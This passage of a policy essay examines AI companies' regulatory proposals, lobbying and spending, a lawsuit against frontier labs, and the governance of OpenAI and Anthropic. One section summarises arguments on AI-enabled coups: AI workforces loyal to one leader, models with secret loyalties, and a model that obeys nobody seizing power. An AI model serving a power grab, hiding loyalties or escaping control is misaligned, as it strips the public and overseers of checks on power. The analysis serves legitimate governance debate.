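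But the charge of capture doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test so far, because Congress has adopted none of the proposals and no policy has changed. The proposals don't fit the charge very well either. Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own company's training and releases, states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they negligently cause. A firm seeking protection from competitors would usually want one lenient national law and some immunity from liability.

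Legislators can address much of Sacks's objection by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI takes a similar approach. It applies only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and its strictest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. But small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and customise, which leaves the models with few guardrails. An exemption for start-ups may therefore also cover some of the people the law should restrain.

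Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, objects instead to an industry designing its own oversight. His objection applies even if nobody wants to hurt start-ups, because a company that helps choose the test can choose one it expects to pass, perhaps without realizing it.

Altman and Brockman, for example, propose in their memo to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and can be used to compare models. But developers can make a model much better at hacking or research through later training that does not improve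 its prediction of ordinary text, and a limit based only on perplexity would miss those gains. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by saying the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The accord has a related weakness, because each company will hire its own auditor. Boeing likewise paid the employees who represented the regulator in certifying the 737 MAX. An outside firm is more independent than an employee, but it still hopes to keep its client. Amodei compares Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is apt except that the supervisors work for the state.

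A defender of the companies can answer that few outsiders know enough to design good tests, and that waiting for the government to acquire the expertise would mean years without oversight. That is a good reason for a regulator to ask the companies for help and publish what they send, but a weaker reason to let them choose the measure, set the limit and pay the inspector.

### What they paid for in politics

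Companies' positions on particular bills are a better test of their sincerity than general calls for regulation, and OpenAI's record on bills is more awkward than Anthropic's. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its draft AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, arguing that the matter belonged to the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments to the same bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the narrower California law that passed a year later, and it opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

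Spending on the 2026 elections shows a similar split. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund on the other side, says it wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. It reported raising $125 million in 2025, and its biggest donors included Greg Brockman, his wife and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI.

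Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The donation could be consistent with the memo he signed in November calling for shared limits, since someone can want strict national or international rules and still think that fifty sets of state rules would be a mess. He may also have changed his mind after July. But by the time he signed the memo, he had already helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who had got some limits passed. What he funds next will be better evidence of his views than the memo.

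Meta also signed the accord. The New York Times reported in February that the company planned to spend $65 million supporting candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent more than $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover many subjects and don't show what the lobbyists asked for, so they are better evidence of a company's influence than of its sincerity.

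Anthropic's record has a gap too. According to Mowshowitz, the three bills that Amodei supports by name in his November essay are the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. All three concern exports of chips or the machines that make them, so they would mainly restrain Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them. The rules that would restrain Anthropic are still an outline of five principles. If a bill contained them, the company could show that it will spend money to be regulated.

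### A lawsuit built on the leaders' warnings

On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity.

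The law used in this case doesn't require the companies to have broken any other rule. California's Supreme Court held in 1999, in a dispute between mobile phone companies, that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. A company has a safe harbour if the legislature has actually permitted what it did, but the court said that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. So the companies won't be able to get the case dismissed just by arguing that no law stopped them. The same distinction undermines premise 2.

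The groups still face serious difficulties. Since 2004, private parties who sue under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a possible future catastrophe hasn't yet caused any such loss. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry when Congress and the state legislature have considered the subject and chosen milder rules.

The leaders' statements help the groups prove that the companies foresaw the danger. They are weaker evidence that the danger is large, since a chief executive's estimate is still an opinion, and they don't show that carrying on is unfair. Amodei could reply that he gave the warnings to get rules that would reduce the risk. That would make him less blameworthy than an executive who kept quiet, although both would have acted with the same knowledge of the danger.

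Amodei also writes in his November essay that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Biffa's neighbours won their case over the smell of its landfill on the same principle. If Amodei is right, his own company could not defend itself by saying it had followed the rules, even if Congress had passed every rule he wants.

Using executives' warnings against them could make other executives more guarded, leaving the public and legislators less informed. The effect may be limited for companies that sell shares, because securities law requires them to disclose serious risks to investors. Anthropic warned buyers in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

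## Personal power over advanced AI: leaders, boards and the state

A few executives decided on the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and they could have decided against them. One of them, Dario Amodei, told a podcast host in February that there was "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, adds that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, though founders can give away money and keep control of their company.

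According to the rules-of-the-game defence, people who dislike what a player does should change the rules. When the player is a chief executive, the strength of this defence depends on whether others can stop him. The nearest rule-makers are the company's board and whoever wrote the charter's rules for choosing directors. Employees can also refuse his orders, and governments can pass laws.

### Why AI could replace the people who refuse

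Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main reason for concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many other people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technical staff.
2. Some of those people may refuse, or warn others, and this deters leaders from trying.
3. AI that can do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.
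4. AI systems might obey whoever controls them, even when a person in the same job would not.
5. So a small group, or even one person, could seize power in a country where nobody could do so today.

Step 2 has historical support. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take over the government, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

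An illegal order is more likely to be stopped if it takes many people to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that an order needs 100 people, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to about 77%. Real people are less of a safeguard than this suggests, because they copy one another and a leader can pick loyal ones, but an order that needs fewer people is still more likely to be carried out.

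AI labour would also strengthen premise 3, that someone else would have done it. A soldier who refuses an order today may be hard to replace. If a machine can replace the soldier immediately, refusing still keeps the soldier from doing wrong but no longer protects anyone.

Davidson and his co-authors are most concerned about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a group controlling superintelligence could be strong enough to ignore political checks. Power could also shift without anyone planning a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how governments could come to depend on a company's AI for critical work, which would give the company power over them that no voter had approved.

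### Replies to the argument

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration of power alone doesn't establish a catastrophe, so someone who predicts one should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The paper doesn't address Davidson and his co-authors directly, but this is a reasonable demand to make of these forecasts. Davidson and his co-authors do explain why refusal might fail. It is harder to explain why rival companies and governments would fail too, since they would have AI of their own.

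The leading American companies are currently so close in capability that nobody has exclusive access to the most advanced AI for long. This is the best reason to doubt that a company could seize power soon. The reason is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because a three-month lead could then grow into a large difference in capability. Spreading powerful AI more widely is not a simple remedy, because it is harder to monitor how thousands of people use it.

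Another reply is that AI systems may refuse too. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models not to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a frightened official. But the company trains the model, so its leaders would have to agree to limit their own power. And if the model obeys nobody reliably, a leader who uses it to take power may lose that power to the model, which would leave everyone else no safer.

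Automation might also leave more people involved than step 3 assumes. Software that makes each researcher more productive also makes hiring researchers more worthwhile, at least for a while, and AI could help auditors as much as it helps executives. Nobody has tried a coup of this kind, so the case for expecting one depends on forecasts of what AI will do, but the risk can be worth guarding against even if those forecasts are uncertain.

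### Whether to judge the leader or the race

People who worry about this power disagree about how much to focus on particular leaders. In an online exchange about Sam Altman, one participant credited him with putting people concerned about AI safety on OpenAI's board. Another replied that OpenAI had received something in return. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million and took a board seat, and this support made OpenAI more respectable to researchers who might otherwise have criticised it. A third objected that the discussion treated Altman as uniquely scheming, and that the focus on individuals came more from tribal feeling than from level-headed analysis of what mattered.

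The structural version of this objection is that competition determines what kind of person leads an AI company. Investors, customers and ambitious engineers reward the company that moves fastest, so a cautious chief executive either speeds up or loses ground to a faster rival. If Altman had never gone into AI, someone much like him would be running a leading company, and criticizing him doesn't change the incentives.

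The other side gave practical reasons for judging leaders. Governments may treat AI companies as ordinary start-ups if their executives seem responsible, and more like people building weapons if they don't, so officials need to know how hard the companies are really trying to act responsibly. Researchers choose employers partly by their reputation for safety, and can waste years of work if that reputation is undeserved. In some situations, a safe method may exist but require more time or money, and the outcome will depend on whether the person in charge is willing to use it.

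OpenAI's leadership changes in November 2023 offer evidence for both sides. After dismissing Altman, the board appointed Emmett Shear, who had said that autumn that AI development should slow down sharply, so leaders do differ. But Shear lasted about three days before investors and staff got Altman back, as the structural account would predict.

The structural account is also a poor reason to withhold blame. The claim that the race would have produced another like him is the replaceability argument applied to a whole career. At most, it shows that removing one person wouldn't have prevented the harm, not that he had no choice. Companies competing in the same race took different positions on the same Californian bill, so competition left their leaders some room to choose.

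Another view is that the answer shouldn't depend on what the leader is like. In another online debate, the two participants imagined a king who orders everyone to take a new vaccine that many experts think is deadly. One thought the king had a strong incentive to be careful, because he would take it too. The other answered that rulers often talk themselves into policies that hurt their own families, especially when the reward is glory and the danger is years away. An AI executive who would die in the catastrophe he risks is in the same position as the king. He probably doesn't want a disaster, but his estimate of the risk could still be wrong.

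James Madison made a similar case for the American constitution in 1788, when he wrote that if men were angels, "no government would be necessary". People who hold this view can still judge individual leaders, since they need some way to notice when a leader has become a danger. But the check has to work on bad leaders as well as good ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to write such checks into their constitutions.

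### OpenAI's board and the limits of its authority

OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015. Altman later testified that they did so partly because they thought nobody's intentions were good enough for AI to be "under the control of any one person". In 2019 they added a business that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their stake for the first investors. The non-profit's board controlled the business and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to the investors.

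On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness at a trial in 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the directors who had voted against him had agreed to leave the board.

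Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the right to dismiss him. The law firm that later reviewed the episode found they had acted within their discretion, though it found his conduct did not require his removal. But the directors had no workable remedy, because using their power would have left them in charge of an empty company. This was partly their own fault, because they gave staff and investors almost no explanation. A board that had prepared its case and lined up a successor might have done better.

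In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to change the rule with a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop this. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

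The restructuring went through that October. It made the business a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, and removed the limit on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release. At the time, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people ran the company and supervised it.

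In this case the player, OpenAI, asked for a weaker rule, and outside officials made it accept a compromise. That compromise may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so it could sell its shares at a good price.

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman in court of breaking a charitable trust. He told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". According to Fortune (2026), he wanted an end to the for-profit structure and $150 billion in damages for charity. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a non-profit, and that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control.

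On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form. OpenAI won without any court deciding whether its leaders had betrayed the charity, so the outcome, like the Bank of England's immunity over BCCI, does not settle who was to blame.

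### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, tried to build a stronger check. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that a group of trustees holds a special class of shares. The shares at first let them choose one of five directors, and the number was to rise until they chose a majority. Anthropic says that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they should find it easier than investors to put its mission first.

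The trustees got their majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined a board that had grown to seven, but they soon lost it in practice. One of the directors they had chosen resigned in May, and loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei normally entitled to break a tie. The trustees had left their power to outvote the founders unused for months, even though nobody had overruled them.

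When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, a new charter added a power on the other side. It gave a company owned by the seven founders a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, works out the effect on the board:

| Who votes | Share of the general vote | Directors they choose |
|---|---|---|
| The founders' company | 50.1% | Three of seven, since it can outvote all the others |
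| All ordinary shareholders | 49.9% | None without the founders' agreement |
| Amazon, Google and other holders of non-voting shares | None | None |
| The trust | Separate rights | Four of seven |

The trust still formally has the final say, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

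The founders can fairly argue that without their share, investors who cared only about profit could elect three directors and press the company to cut its spending on safety. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company but have no general vote. The founders' share protects Anthropic from those owners, though not from the founders themselves. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark in February, because the founders must have acquired 50.1% of the votes deliberately.

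The trust is hard to judge from outside. Before the sale, loops complained that its governing agreement was secret. The existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic, and can serve any number of one-year terms. That protects them from shareholders but leaves the public no way to replace a weak trustee. The trust has had no open conflict with the founders like the one at OpenAI, so nobody knows whether it would win one.

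The two companies' rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who wrote it | Who could change it | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board can dismiss its chief executive | The founders | The board | The dismissal was lawful but lasted five days |
| OpenAI's non-profit controls the business | The founders | The board, unless the attorneys general objected | Control survived in 2025, but the limit on investors' returns did not |
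| Anthropic's trust chooses most directors | The founders and their lawyers | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Not yet tested in a dispute |

In every row, the people the rule restrains helped write it. The rules still have some value, and founders who limit their own power deserve some credit. But a founder who drafts the charter can't later excuse what he did by saying the charter allowed it, just as the dye works couldn't cite a permit it had written. The player met real resistance in only one case, and it came from officials OpenAI had not appointed.

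### Employees as a check

In 2023, OpenAI's staff defeated its board and brought back the leader the board had fired, which shows how much power skilled employees can have when a company can't replace them. They may have believed in him, but they also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion and might have fallen through without him.

Employees have restrained companies too. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter opposing a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and a few resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

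Staff can also warn outsiders, if the company lets them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after journalists exposed it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI now protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

These checks depend on the company needing its employees. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes in its filing a business plan built on AI that helps make better AI, and says it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If the plan works, an engineer's threat to resign will matter less. An executive may bring this about without aiming for it, since AI workers may be cheaper and faster. But an executive who foresees this can't count on his staff to restrain him later, and has less excuse for putting off other checks.

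### A player who may outgrow the rule-makers

People who say "If you don't like it, change the rules" assume that the rule-makers still can. In the earlier cases they could: Boeing deceived its regulator, but Congress was still able to pass a law the next year. The worry about advanced AI is that a player may gain power so quickly that it can ignore any new rules by the time the rule-makers act.

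No AI company is close to this today. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, roughly what the American government spends in six days. Governments also have police, courts and armies. Still, a company could start turning its lead into lasting power well before it was stronger than a state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that leading firms or countries might use a temporary advantage to shape regulation in their favour, so that the advantage would no longer depend on their technology.

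Suppose the dye works is growing so fast that in two years most families in the town will depend on it for wages. The river authority could cap its discharge now, but by then no official would dare to. If the manager promises today to obey any cap the authority adopts, that promise matters only if the authority adopts one soon. If he knows this and spends the two years lobbying for delay, he is waiting for the rules to stop applying to him rather than relying on them.

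This gives a player that expects to become very powerful some duties that an ordinary firm doesn't have. It should not use its present lead to weaken the people who might later have to restrain it. It should also accept checks that it can't remove by itself, while others are still strong enough to enforce them. Anthropic's outside evaluators are a useful step, but Anthropic invited them and can ask them to leave. A law requiring them would be harder to undo, and so would a published charter that the founders could not amend without consent from outside the company.

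An executive who accepts limits on his power because his company may outgrow its government loses little if that forecast is wrong, since the company would have had to obey the government anyway. A more serious objection is that rules adopted early may be bad and hard to change. That is a reason to begin with rules that keep people informed and leave several bodies able to intervene, before setting detailed limits on the technology.

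For rule-makers, the change is in what counts as a workable remedy, the third condition for holding them at fault. Normally a legislature can wait to act until the harm is clear and the evidence is better. Suppose instead that a law takes three years to pass and put into force, and that in four years the leading company will be too strong to regulate. Legislators then have one year to start. If lobbyists delay them by 18 months, which would be unremarkable for a tax bill, the law arrives six months too late. Nobody knows the real dates, and legislators who are told that the deadline is near should ask for the reasoning. But the uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, because the deadline could also be earlier than they think.

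### Whether the state is the greater danger

All this assumes that power is safer with the rule-makers than with the player, which many people doubt. States already have armies and prisons, and they have killed far more people than companies have. To seize power with an obedient AI workforce, a chief executive would have to defeat a government, whereas a president would already control the government and would only need to ignore courts and voters. Davidson and his co-authors also count heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power.

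The American government gave critics an example in 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two laws meant to protect military supply chains, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the department's designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A private company had restrained the state by refusing to cooperate, much as the KGB officers had in 1991, and it could do so only because the government did not own the model.

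The example can also support the other side. A court ruled against the government, and voters can remove a president. Nobody outside Anthropic elected Amodei, and his limits on surveillance and weapons lasted because he chose to keep them, when a different chief executive might have dropped them. A democratic state has more checks than a company, but those checks depend heavily on officials and soldiers who can refuse orders, and AI might replace them.

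The danger from the state is a weak reason to leave the companies unregulated, though it is a good reason to be careful about which powers the state gets. Legislators can let a regulator block a training run, subject to appeal in the courts, without letting the president take the finished model.
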